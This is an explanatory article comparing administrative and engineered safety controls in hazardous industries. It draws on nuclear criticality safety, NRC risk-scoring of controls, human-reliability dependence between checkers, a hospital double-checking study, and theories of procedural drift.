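# Administrative and engineered controls: how safety rules that people must enforce degrade in hazardous industries

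## Safety controls and the criticality hazard

Administrative controls are safety measures that work only if people carry them out, such as limits, procedures, checks and sign-offs. Engineered controls are built into equipment, such as a guard over a saw blade or a valve that shuts when the pressure climbs. Hazardous industries use both, but safety professionals have preferred engineered controls for most of a century because a guard stays on the saw even when no supervisor is present. With a written rule, someone has to follow it every time, and usually someone else has to notice when that stops happening.

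The difference between administrative and engineered controls matters a great deal in nuclear criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions in plants that handle uranium and plutonium. A worker in these plants can break a rule and see nothing change. The difference also matters in aviation and medicine, and it has recently become a question for AI systems, since many of the limits on them are policies and approvals that people have to enforce.

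### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls is the usual way to sort safety measures. In CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) lists five levels, from most to least preferred: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

In one hypothetical warehouse, the lamps hang ten metres above the floor and someone has to climb a ladder to change them. Elimination means that nobody climbs. The guidance sheet *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) gives "doing work at ground level rather than at heights" as an example, and here the owner could hang the lamps on winches and lower them. Substitution replaces the process with a less dangerous one, such as using a long lamp-changing pole from a two-metre platform, which reduces the possible fall to two metres. An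 engineering control leaves the work at ten metres but puts a barrier between the worker and the drop, such as a fixed walkway with a guardrail. With an administrative control, the worker still climbs the ladder, but the employer sets rules (trained staff only, a colleague at the foot, no climbing at the end of a long shift). Protective equipment, here a harness, limits how far the worker can fall, provided that he has clipped the line on.

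An undated chart, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, distinguishes the levels by what they require. Engineering controls require a physical change to the workplace, administrative controls require a worker or employer to *do* something, and protective equipment requires workers to *wear* something.

Engineered controls can be passive or active. The guardrail is passive because it works by its shape and strength alone, so nothing has to happen at the moment of danger. An active control needs a device to respond. For example, if the walkway crosses the path of an overhead crane, an interlock can cut the crane's power when the walkway gate opens, but a switch has to sense the gate and a relay has to move. The administrative version of the same protection is a sign telling the crane driver to look before moving the crane, which depends on the driver remembering to do so.

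*The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls*, a trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, ranks administrative controls by how much they change the surroundings and how little effort they require from workers. Warnings rank highest, followed by forms and checklists, work practices such as job rotation, written procedures, and finally training. The ranking is one writer's reasoning and is not based on measurements. The article also says that a well-designed administrative control often works better than a badly designed engineered one, so the general hierarchy of controls has exceptions.

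### Where the ranking came from

In *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, traced the idea of a hierarchy of controls to a 1938 American standard for protective equipment. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* instead credits the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, with introducing the hierarchy in 1950. The commentary to the 1938 standard illustrated the preference with granite cutting, recommending an exhaust system to draw off the dust rather than letting it fill the air and then handing out masks. A 1959 revision moved the preference from the commentary into the text of the standard. Under a paragraph in the 1969 version, employers were to prevent contamination by engineering controls "as far as feasible". In 1971 the new federal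 regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), copied that paragraph word for word into its respirator rule.

The people who built the ranking were mostly comparing ventilation with respirators and said much less about rules. Administrative controls usually ranked in the middle, but their place was unsettled. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that OSHA ranked them equally with engineering controls for some hazards, and that OSHA's noise rule accepted either. For injuries, as opposed to dust and fumes, the National Safety Council's manual listed elimination first, followed by guarding, training, and protective equipment.

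On CDC's page, NIOSH now explains the order by saying that the top three levels "control exposures without significant human interaction", while the bottom two require "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". The Office of Technology Assessment had made the same argument at more length. A ventilation system, once installed and maintained, runs without supervision, and an inspector can measure what it does. A respirator programme is much harder to inspect because people tend to behave well while someone is watching, so the mask use an inspector sees may not be typical. The same is true of any written procedure. Enclosing a hazard also lets an employer keep masks, the last line of defence, in reserve.

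However, engineering controls can be expensive. When OSHA reconsidered its lead standard, it estimated that compliance would cost a group of industries nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million if employers could use respirators. Hardware also takes time to design and install, while a rule can take effect the same day. These differences may partly explain why people trying to control a risk so often write a rule. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of hospital safety projects, classified 42 risk controls that four clinical teams had proposed: 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution.

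### The evidence for the ranking

An older version of NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* page described the upper levels as "potentially more effective". The current page drops "potentially", though the evidence supports part of the ranking well and the rest hardly at all.

The best comparison comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 100 studies covering 120 interventions, with searches up to July 2015. In one randomised trial of engineering controls, the odds of injury straight after the change were about a third of those in the comparison group (odds ratio 0.33). Controlled before-and-after studies with up to a year of follow-up gave a ratio of 0.28. The randomised result over that same period was much weaker, at 0.72, and its confidence interval of 0.29 to 1.83 is compatible with no effect.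 Enforcement of safety law by inspectors gave ratios between 0.86 and 0.99, and coaching individual workers had little or no effect.

For administrative controls, though, the reviewers found only two studies. One looked at a crime-prevention scheme in small liquor stores, and the other at whether nurses stopped recapping used needles after their hospitals adopted new precautions. The reviewers called the evidence insufficient and gave no estimate of the effect. Their conclusion that the results agree with the hierarchy therefore rests mostly on evidence that engineering controls work better than training, campaigns and coaching. That literature contains no good trial comparing a physical guard with a rule.

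The review also found that engineering controls had larger effects when they worked regardless of what workers decided than when someone had to choose to use the equipment. This finding bears more directly on NIOSH's stated reason. One programme gave staff lifting equipment for moving patients, along with training and new procedures. Back injuries fell while the programme was being introduced and fell less afterwards, which the people who ran it blamed on reduced funding, trouble storing the equipment and fading interest. Although the programme included an engineering control, much of it depended on people, and its effect weakened as the effect of a rule might.

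One counterexample involves eye protection, which belongs to the lowest level of the hierarchy of controls. An employer of metalworkers in Norway made it compulsory, gave two warnings and then dismissed anyone who still refused. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement was still there ten years later. The study reported simple rates over time from one setting, so something else may have contributed, but a fall of more than 90 per cent is hard to dismiss.

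Other reviews don't settle whether engineered controls work better than administrative ones. The Cochrane review *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers*, which searched the literature to April 2017, found that regional training, campaigns and inspections may not reduce injuries on building sites, while subsidies for replacing scaffolding may. This fits the hierarchy of controls, but the review also found that a broad safety campaign within a single company may work, and the evidence was of very low quality throughout. The preference for engineered controls is therefore based more on reasoning than on trials. The reasoning is good, and it is strongest for controls that have to work for years without supervision.

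### What a chain reaction needs

Plants that process uranium or plutonium have a hazard that shows the difference between hardware and rules unusually clearly. Certain heavy atoms, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, are fissile, meaning they can split when a neutron strikes them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron can split another atom or be lost, either because an atom absorbs it without splitting or because it escapes through the material's surface.

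The reaction dies out or grows depending on the neutron multiplication factor *k*, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. N neutrons become N × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If *k* is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons fall to about five after 50 generations. If *k* is 1.01, they grow to about 1,600 after 50 generations and roughly 21 million after 1,000 generations, and a generation can last less than a thousandth of a second. The system is critical when *k* = 1. A criticality accident happens when a system unintentionally reaches or passes that point, and the burst of radiation can kill people nearby.

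Four things do most to govern *k*.

Mass is the most obvious factor in criticality, since more fissile atoms give each neutron more chances to hit one. Shape matters because fission happens throughout the material's volume, while neutrons escape through its surface. The share that escapes therefore depends on the ratio of surface area to volume. For a sphere of radius *r*, this ratio is 3/*r*, so a bigger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. A sphere has the least surface area for its volume, which makes it the worst shape for storing fissile material.

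Moderation is the slowing of neutrons by light atoms, especially the hydrogen in water. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so less than a kilogram of it dissolved in water can go critical, whereas a bare sphere of the metal needs tens of kilograms. But water also absorbs neutrons and spreads the fissile atoms apart, so past a certain point adding more makes the mixture safer. Plants also add absorbers, which are materials such as boron and cadmium that take up neutrons without undergoing fission.

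Water or concrete around a vessel also affects safety by reflecting escaping neutrons back into it. Two vessels that are each safe alone can become unsafe if someone places them too close together, because neutrons from each enter the other. These factors have opposing effects, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draft safety guide *Criticality Safety for Facilities and Activities Handling Fissionable Material* (2010) warns that *k* often changes in ways that seem counter-intuitive.

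### The narrow vessel and the mass limit

A plant can store uranium solution in a tall, narrow cylinder. The curved wall has an area of 2π*rh* and the cylinder holds a volume of π*r*²*h*, so the ratio of wall area to volume is 2/*r*, regardless of height. Adding more solution raises the level, but the liquid is no further from the wall, and the share of neutrons that leak out through it stays the same. If the radius is small enough, the solution stays subcritical at any height. Such a cylinder is a passive engineered control because it prevents criticality even if a worker is tired, misreads the label or loses count of the batches.

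The plant could also use an ordinary wide tank with a mass limit, a rule that caps the grams of uranium in the tank. The tank is big enough to hold a critical amount, so somebody has to weigh or sample each batch, know how much is already inside (including whatever has settled at the bottom), add the figures correctly and stop in time. The next shift has to do the same, working from the log. An active engineered control would sit between the two, such as a monitor that measures the uranium in the feed pipe and closes a valve when the reading is too high. This equipment isn't subject to fatigue, but the monitor can drift out of calibration and the valve can stick.

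Even the narrow vessel is safe only under certain conditions. According to the IAEA draft, someone still has to verify that the material is the kind the designers assumed, because a diameter that is safe for slightly enriched uranium may not be safe for highly enriched uranium. The vessel also protects only the liquid inside it, so the solution loses that protection once a worker drains it into a wider container.

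The mass limit is so vulnerable because workers get no warning as they approach criticality. They cannot see, hear or feel the difference between a tank at *k* = 0.98 and one at 0.5, and the IAEA draft notes that they will get "no obvious indication that neutron multiplication is increasing". Criticality alarms respond to the radiation from an accident that has already begun, so they help people escape but cannot prevent the accident. The draft also warns that conditions can "creep" over the years as plant ages or production pressure grows, and it counts human error and failures of supervision among the causes of nearly all the criticality accidents known at the time.

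### Double contingency and the order of preference

Because any one measure can fail, criticality specialists design to the double contingency principle. As the IAEA draft states it, a criticality accident cannot occur unless at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent events happen. The designer has to show that each event is acceptably improbable and that no common cause could bring about both. Two checks by the same worker from the same wrong label would not be independent, because the label error would make both checks fail.

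The draft counts two events as "concurrent" if the later one happens before anybody has removed the consequences of the earlier one, even if they are years apart. If a worker overfills a tank in March and nobody finds out, the plant is one event away from an accident until somebody does. The principle therefore depends on people detecting the first failure, and a plant where failures often go unnoticed may have much less protection than its paperwork shows.

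ANSI/ANS-8.1, the American consensus standard for handling fissile material outside reactors, contains the double contingency principle and advises plants to prefer equipment of limited dimensions to administrative controls where practicable. Its companion, ANSI/ANS-8.19, covers administrative practices, including the duties of managers and supervisors and the upkeep of procedures. The US Department of Energy holds its nuclear contractors to this family of standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial plants, requires designers of new fuel facilities to prefer engineered controls to administrative ones as far as practicable (10 CFR 70.64).

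The IAEA's drafts suggest a similar preference. The 2010 draft names passive safety and fault tolerance as vital parts of its approach. The contents list of a later draft, IAEA's *Criticality Safety for Facilities and Activities Handling Fissile Material* (2012), puts passive engineered measures first, then active engineered measures, then administrative ones, though an order of headings is weaker evidence than a stated ranking. The agency's current guide, IAEA's *Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material* (2022), accepts control by "engineered and/or administrative measures".

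The terms "and/or" and "where practicable" allow a good deal of discretion. Laboratories handle small, changing quantities for which nobody will build special vessels, and old plants have to use their existing tanks. Double contingency allows both of its barriers to be written rules, so a plant can meet it with a wide tank as long as someone can argue that workers are unlikely to break either rule and that breaking one would not make it easier to break the other.

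## How much protection a rule is credited with

A plant that relies on two written rules has to show that workers are unlikely to break either one, so it needs a scale for rating how likely that is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes one for plants that process nuclear fuel. NRC staff review licence applications using the *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications (NUREG-1520)*, and an appendix to its third chapter works through a method for scoring controls. The scores in the latest revision, NRC (2015), are the same as those in an early draft of the appendix, NRC's *Example Procedure for Risk Evaluation* (2001).

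The scoring method exists because of a regulation, 10 CFR 70.61, that sorts accidents by how badly they could hurt people. An accident has "high" consequences if, for example, a worker could receive more than 1 sievert of radiation, roughly the dose at which radiation sickness sets in. An unshielded chain reaction would normally count. These accidents must be "highly unlikely". Each applicant defines that phrase, in words alone if it chooses, and must list the controls that keep them that unlikely. NRC offers the scoring method as one acceptable approach, and several plants have used it or a variant of it.

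### What a worker scores beside a machine

The simplest version gives each kind of protection a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | Protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | One trained worker with enough time to respond |
| 2 | One active engineered control, tested regularly |
| 3 | One passive engineered control, tested regularly, or an active one with a trained worker as backup |
| 4 | Two independent engineered controls, tested regularly |

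An analyst first estimates how often the accident would happen with no controls and writes the yearly frequency as a power of ten. Once in ten years is 10⁻¹, so the starting index is −1. The analyst then subtracts the control's score. An active device scores 2, which lowers the index to −3, or once in a thousand years. Each point is worth a factor of ten, so a single worker is credited with making the accident ten times rarer and a narrow vessel with making it a thousand times rarer.

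NRC warns that these scores are only illustrative, since two controls with the same score can differ widely in reliability. Its 2005 draft staff guidance, *Qualitative Criteria for Evaluation of Likelihood*, divides administrative controls into "simple" and "enhanced" ones. In an enhanced control, equipment prompts the worker to act, such as an alarm that signals him to close a valve. The guidance keeps the usual preference for enhanced controls over simple ones, but tells analysts not to rely on the type of control alone. For example, a storage container may seldom leak, but a plant with a thousand of them is much more likely to have a leak somewhere than a plant with one.

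The 2015 revision also has two tables with more detail. The first covers controls that have to be in place all the time. A single rule is expected to fail every one to three years, a single active device may fail a few times in the life of the plant, and a single passive device should go 30 years without failing. The second covers controls that have to work when needed. A worker responding to a rare, unplanned event gets a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. A rule that workers follow in routine, planned operations, such as a familiar daily check, gets 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the same range as a single active device such as an interlock.

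An analyst shouldn't claim an index better than −1 for any control unless the plant has good "management measures", meaning maintenance, training, audits and a system for approving changes to equipment. NRC points out that all management measures are administrative, and that a poor system for approving changes could easily defeat a passive control. For example, the narrow vessel keeps its score of 3 only while someone makes sure it isn't replaced with a wider one.

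### The line at one in 100,000

In the scoring method, "highly unlikely" means less than 10⁻⁵ per accident per year, or once in 100,000 years for each way an accident could happen. The 2001 draft shows where the number came from. NRC's goal was that the industry should have no accidental criticalities. NRC interpreted this as no more than one in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, and estimated that the whole industry had about 1,000 possible accidents of this kind. Dividing one by the other gives the limit:

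0.01 per year ÷ 1,000 possible accidents = 10⁻⁵ per accident per year.

The result depends on the figure of 1,000 possible accidents, which was a round estimate. If the industry had 5,000 and each was as likely as the limit allows, it could expect a criticality every 20 years. The 2015 revision keeps the limit and the goal of one criticality in 100 years, which it describes as accurate to within an order of magnitude, but it explains the limit without giving a count of possible accidents. NRC adds that it expects the likelihood of most accidents to be well below the limit where feasible.

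The draft also compares the limit with ordinary industrial risk. A plant with 100 possible high-consequence accidents, each as likely as the limit allows, would have one about every thousand years, and such accidents generally kill someone. An average factory with 250 manufacturing workers could expect a death at work about every hundred years.

A second threshold, 10⁻⁴, defines "unlikely" for less serious accidents, and its derivation is even looser. NRC took the recent average of 0.4 serious radiation exposures a year among all its licensees, allotted a tenth of that to fuel plants and again divided by 1,000. This gave 4 × 10⁻⁵, which NRC rounded up to 10⁻⁴ because nobody had yet counted the accidents. These thresholds are reasonable for sorting designs into groups, but a plant's meeting one by a factor of two is weak evidence that it is safe.

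### When the check decays

Most accidents need several things to go wrong, so analysts calculate an accident's frequency by multiplication. If something challenges the controls *f* times a year, and two independent controls fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ when challenged, the accident happens *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ times a year.

Suppose that a process sends overly concentrated uranium solution towards a wide tank once in ten years. An interlock should detect it and close a valve, and it fails 1 time in 1,000. A worker should also sample the solution and stop the transfer, and he misses the problem 1 time in 100. The result is

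0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year.

That is once in a million years, which is ten times better than the "highly unlikely" line. Now suppose that the sampling becomes a formality. The laboratory is slow, the results are always fine, and workers start the transfer before the answer comes back. If the check now misses the problem 1 time in 2, the accident frequency becomes

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

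This accident is now fifty times as likely as before and five times as likely as the limit allows, although the interlock works as well as it did. The safety analysis still lists the check as missing 1 problem in 100. The worker could have missed up to 1 problem in 10 before the total risk reached the limit.

The design also had less safety margin than it first appeared to. Both of its failure probabilities come from the favourable end of NRC's ranges. At the other end, the interlock fails 1 time in 100 and the worker 1 time in 10, which gives 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the limit. The simple scores give the same result, because a starting index of −1, less 2 for the device and 1 for the worker, is −4. The plant passes only if it can justify more than the basic credit for both controls. NRC suggests using the least favourable value when an analyst lacks the detail to choose within a range.

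The 2015 revision has an annex on how to use the method, which NRC wrote after reviewing plants' analyses and finding that people understood the method differently. One mistake it covers is particularly easy to make with rules. For example, a worker who has to sample each batch before transfer might forget 1 time in 100, and an analyst might enter this as −2. But if the plant runs 100 batches a year, the worker will forget about once a year, so the correct index is 0. The analyst has treated a probability per batch as a frequency per year and overstated the protection by a factor of 100.

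The total also depends on how long the first problem lasts. In the appendix's worked example, a blender leaks enough uranium powder onto the floor to go critical if water reaches it. The leak has an index of −1 and the arrival of water −2. The powder is expected to lie there for only an hour, which adds −4, so the total is −7. If water is on the floor first and stays for eight hours before the leak, the total is −6. These low totals depend heavily on someone finding and cleaning up the first problem quickly. If the powder lay unnoticed for a month, the duration would contribute only −1 and the total would be −4, which fails.

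For plants that define "highly unlikely" in words, NRC is stricter about rules than the double contingency principle alone would suggest. One simple rule that workers must apply regularly doesn't count even as "unlikely to fail" if a single slip would cause an accident. Two simple rules "would not normally qualify" as highly unlikely to fail unless the plant has strengthened them, particularly by making them more independent of each other.

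### Why two people are not twice the protection

Independence is harder to establish for people than for valves. Analysts try to quantify it using human reliability analysis. The basic quantity is the human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. If workers misread 3 labels in every 1,000, the human error probability for reading a label is 0.003.

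The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a job into steps, draws the possible successes and failures as a branching tree, gives each step an error probability and combines the probabilities. If one worker weighs a batch wrongly 1 time in 100, and a second worker checking the weight makes the same mistake 1 time in 100, simple multiplication gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong.

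This is true only if the first worker's mistake has no effect on the second worker, and it usually has some. Both may read the same faulty scale, or the second worker may see the first one's figure before looking at the dial, or may trust a longtime colleague. THERP calls this dependence and allows five levels of it. The analyst picks a level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

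In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) restate the handbook's formulas for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. The formulas use *N*, the second person's error probability when working independently. If *N* and the first person's error probability are both 0.01, the formulas give the following values.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second person also fails | Chance that both fail | Times worse than independent |
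|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 15 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

With high dependence, the second person only cuts errors roughly in half, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. That is about fifty times the error rate calculated by assuming the two checks are independent.

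All the formulas have the same structure, which Yang and Park write as a weighted average. With weight *a*, the second person is certain to fail along with the first, and with weight 1 − *a* he fails at his ordinary rate *N*. The weight is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. Even if the second person never made a mistake of his own (*N* = 0), he would still miss 1 in 20 of the first person's errors at low dependence and half of them at high dependence. Training the checker to be more careful hardly changes these rates, but hiding the first person's answer from him or giving him a different scale might change them a great deal.

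The result for high dependence is also close to that of the decayed check in the uranium example, which missed half the problems, so a check can become that unreliable even when nobody skips it.

### Double checks on nine hospital wards

Hospitals are a good place to see how independent second checks are in practice, because nurses perform thousands of them. Many children's hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first one gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

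Seven trained observers, all with nursing or pharmacy qualifications, shadowed the nurses between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., on weekdays and weekends. They recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the patients' medication charts. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the charts to find the errors. The study therefore avoided a weakness of several earlier ones, which relied on nurses to report their own mistakes.

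The hospital's policy was unusually clear. For most medicines, the second nurse had to verify the order, the dose and the preparation independently, and neither nurse was allowed to tell the other what to expect. The observers called a check "primed" if one nurse gave the other any of the details, for example by naming the drug and the amount before handing over the syringe.

Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 (1.0 per cent), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent), and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5 per cent). An auditor who counted second signatures would probably have concluded that nurses were following the rule very well, because a primed check also leaves a second signature.

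The double checks made no detectable difference to the errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers put the odds ratio at 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21. The potential severity of the errors didn't differ clearly either. (The error rates are so high because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, leaving out only errors of timing. Many were minor, and one dose could have several.)

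THERP's dependence levels can be applied to these results to some extent. If the second nurses were reliable, even high dependence would have cut errors roughly in half, giving an odds ratio of 0.5 or less. That lies outside the interval, so the primed checks apparently did worse. But the doses weren't assigned at random, and nurses may have been more likely to skip the check when a dose was simple. Some of the errors may also have been impossible for a second nurse to see, and the comparison group was small, at 231 doses. The study is good evidence that the checks weren't independent, but weaker evidence of how little they achieved.

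Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether independent checks work, because there were almost none to study. They doubt that more training would help much, since the policy was already explicit and the wards were busy. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nursing hours a day and cost around 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

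Optional double checks, however, were associated with fewer errors. The check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these checks were independent, so independence doesn't explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check. Perhaps people check more attentively when one of them is unsure, although nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in other ways.

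Earlier studies had mixed results. In a randomised simulation that Westbrook and colleagues reviewed, researchers planted errors for nurses to find. Seven of 21 pairs told to double-check found them, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to single-check. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors, and in some pairs the second nurse reassured a colleague who had been right to worry. A study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish adult hospital also found fewer errors with double-checking, but it didn't define what counted as a double check.

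An analyst who gave each of these nurses an error probability of 1 in 100 and multiplied the two probabilities would have been wrong about both how often one nurse misses an error and how much protection the second nurse adds.

### How far to trust the numbers

Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the fractions in THERP's dependence formulas. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising the values when data became available. Analysts still use the original values more than forty years later.

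Yang and Park have begun to replace them. They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power, and looked at pairs of actions in which a failure at the first might lead to a failure at the second. If the first action failed in *w* trials and both failed in *m* of them, then *m*/*w* is the chance that the second fails when the first has failed, and the weight *a* follows from the general formula. For the eight pairs they list, *a* ranges from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level of 14 per cent.

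These figures are very rough, because each comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures. Every pair on the list had at least one double failure, so the list leaves out any pair that would have indicated zero dependence. The same student performed both actions, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when a second person checks the first. Professional operators would have been more realistic subjects, but they made too few errors on the simplified simulator to be useful. This is a general problem in measuring human error, because the people whose reliability matters most fail so rarely that an experiment has to be very large to record their errors.

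Yang and Park also needed a value for *N*, but they couldn't get one from their data because they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every later one. They borrowed 0.001 from SPAR-H, a simpler method that multiplies a standard error rate up or down for conditions such as stress and lack of time. The developers of SPAR-H had taken many of those multipliers from THERP and similar sources and used expert judgement for the rest. Two methods may therefore agree on an error probability because one method's figure was copied from the other's, in which case the agreement isn't independent evidence that the figure is right. NRC has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how a newer method adjusts error probabilities to working conditions.

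Multiplying failure rates makes the uncertainty worse. Three checks that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent, but few people who have watched a crew at work would believe that figure. American guidance on human reliability analysis therefore sets minimum values for the combined probability of several human failures, so that analysts can't make an accident seem almost impossible by adding more checks. A minimum is sensible, but it is needed because the methods don't capture all the ways in which one human failure leads to another.

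NRC tells plants to use actual records instead of the generic values wherever such records exist, but often they don't. In the uranium example, a real concentration problem would get past the interlock and reach the worker's check about once in 10,000 years, so the plant will never collect enough cases to learn whether he misses 1 in 100 or 1 in 2. Hardware has this difficulty too, but a plant can pool its experience of a common valve with that of other plants. Under NRC's table, a plant can justify an index of −4 from evidence only if hundreds of similar controls have had no failures in 30 years, and NRC notes that plants can rarely show this.

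In the 2001 draft, NRC gave the shortage of firm data as its reason for requiring two controls against criticality. A plant with a single control might discover through an accident that the control was worse than expected, while a plant with two can discover this when one fails and the other holds. This is a better argument for a second control than any calculated probability, because it doesn't require anyone to know the probabilities in advance.

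The scoring method is still useful because it makes analysts state which controls they are counting on and how often something will challenge them, and it helps different people reach similar answers about similar designs. A comparison between two designs for the same tank is also more trustworthy than either total, since both will share many of the same errors. The entries for human actions remain the weakest, and more supervision won't necessarily fix them. The NRC draft of 2005 cautions against assuming that a plant can reach any level of reliability by making its management measures stricter, and advises starting with a reliable control. The tables also give a rule a single failure rate, which assumes that people follow it as well in its tenth year as in its first month.

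## How working practice moves away from the written rule

People often follow a written rule less closely as the years pass. This is called procedural drift, and it can happen even in a plant where people are competent and want to work safely.

### One shortcut at a time

The sampling check on the wide uranium tank could decay because it delays every transfer but rarely finds a dangerous batch. Suppose that workers transfer 100 batches a year and wait 40 minutes for each laboratory result. They would wait about 67 hours a year, and only one batch in 1,000, or one every ten years, would be dangerously concentrated.

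One evening a worker is behind schedule and starts the transfer before the result arrives. The result is fine, as it almost always is. He has saved 40 minutes, so he does the same the next time he is late, and after a few months he does it when he isn't late. Then a new worker joins the shift and learns the job by watching him. She doesn't think of this as a shortcut, because she has never seen anyone wait. When the laboratory gets busy, she starts sending all her samples together at the end of the shift. This is a small change from what she learned, but it removes the check that the written rule required, because every batch is now in the tank before anyone knows what was in it.

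With only the interlock now protecting the tank, the accident frequency rises to 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the NRC's limit. Both workers could still spend their whole careers at the plant without seeing an accident.

The psychologist James Reason explains the early steps away from a written rule by how people weigh benefits against drawbacks. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008), he points out that a shortcut brings an immediate benefit, while the drawbacks seem remote and an accident unlikely. *Bending the rules* (2016) describes a later stage, when people have broken a rule so routinely that they no longer feel they are breaking it.

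Newcomers may also learn the altered practice from notes kept by their work group. Reason reports a survey of about 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56 per cent of workers and 51 per cent of managers used "black books", informal accounts of how to do each job that work groups wrote and passed on to new members. Reason cites the survey as a personal communication, so its methods are hard to check. It also doesn't establish that the black books were less safe than the official procedures. But if half the managers used them, the gap between the procedures and the work was widely known.

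### Pressure from cost and workload

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered the best-known explanation of why these small changes tend to go in the same direction. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Past the first the business fails economically, past the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work is unsafe.

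Inside the space, people constantly try slightly different ways of doing their jobs. Rasmussen compared this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, and both pressures move practice overall towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign can counter these pressures only while somebody keeps it up.

In this model, danger can increase without anyone deciding to accept it. Replacing the worker who took the last shortcut does little good, because his successor works under the same pressures. Rasmussen argued that if an extra safety measure had prevented the "root cause" of a typical major accident, another cause would probably have set it off later.

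He also explained why several layers of protection can make drift easier. When one layer fails, the others hold, so the person who weakened it sees no effect. How far that person can safely go then depends on what people in other departments have already done to the remaining layers.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Reason adds that only two officers were available to supervise three widely separated operations, and that the captain assumed the doors were shut unless told otherwise. Managers had refused to install warning lights on the bridge because of the expense, but the lights installed on the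 company's other ferries after the accident cost a few hundred pounds each.

Rasmussen's evidence is limited because he relied on court reports of disasters, including Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. These reports leave out companies that faced the same pressures without an accident. His model also has no unit for measuring how far an organisation is from the boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of his ideas that reproduced the drift. The simulation is evidence that such pressures could be enough to cause drift, but not that they do so in any particular plant.

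### Slips and violations

Rasmussen focused on the pressures on a whole organisation, while Reason focused on how individuals depart from rules. Reason separates errors from violations. One kind of error is a slip, in which someone means to do the right thing but does something else, as when a worker at Chernobyl let the reactor's power fall below the level he intended. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually with no intent to harm. Reason says that error rates change little with age or sex, but that young men with a high opinion of their own skill are the most likely to break rules.

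The distinction matters when analysts assign failure probabilities to rules, because a human error probability for misreading a label does not account for workers who have stopped reading labels.

Violations also have different causes. Some are routine corner-cutting, which Reason compares to the muddy tracks people wear across a park when the paved path goes the long way round. Others have more to do with thrills or boredom, as when a ship's officer steers close to another vessel to show off his handling. Exceptional violations happen in rare, often frightening situations. For example, a pipeline inspector trained to stay out of a gas-filled pit may jump in anyway when he sees his partner collapse.

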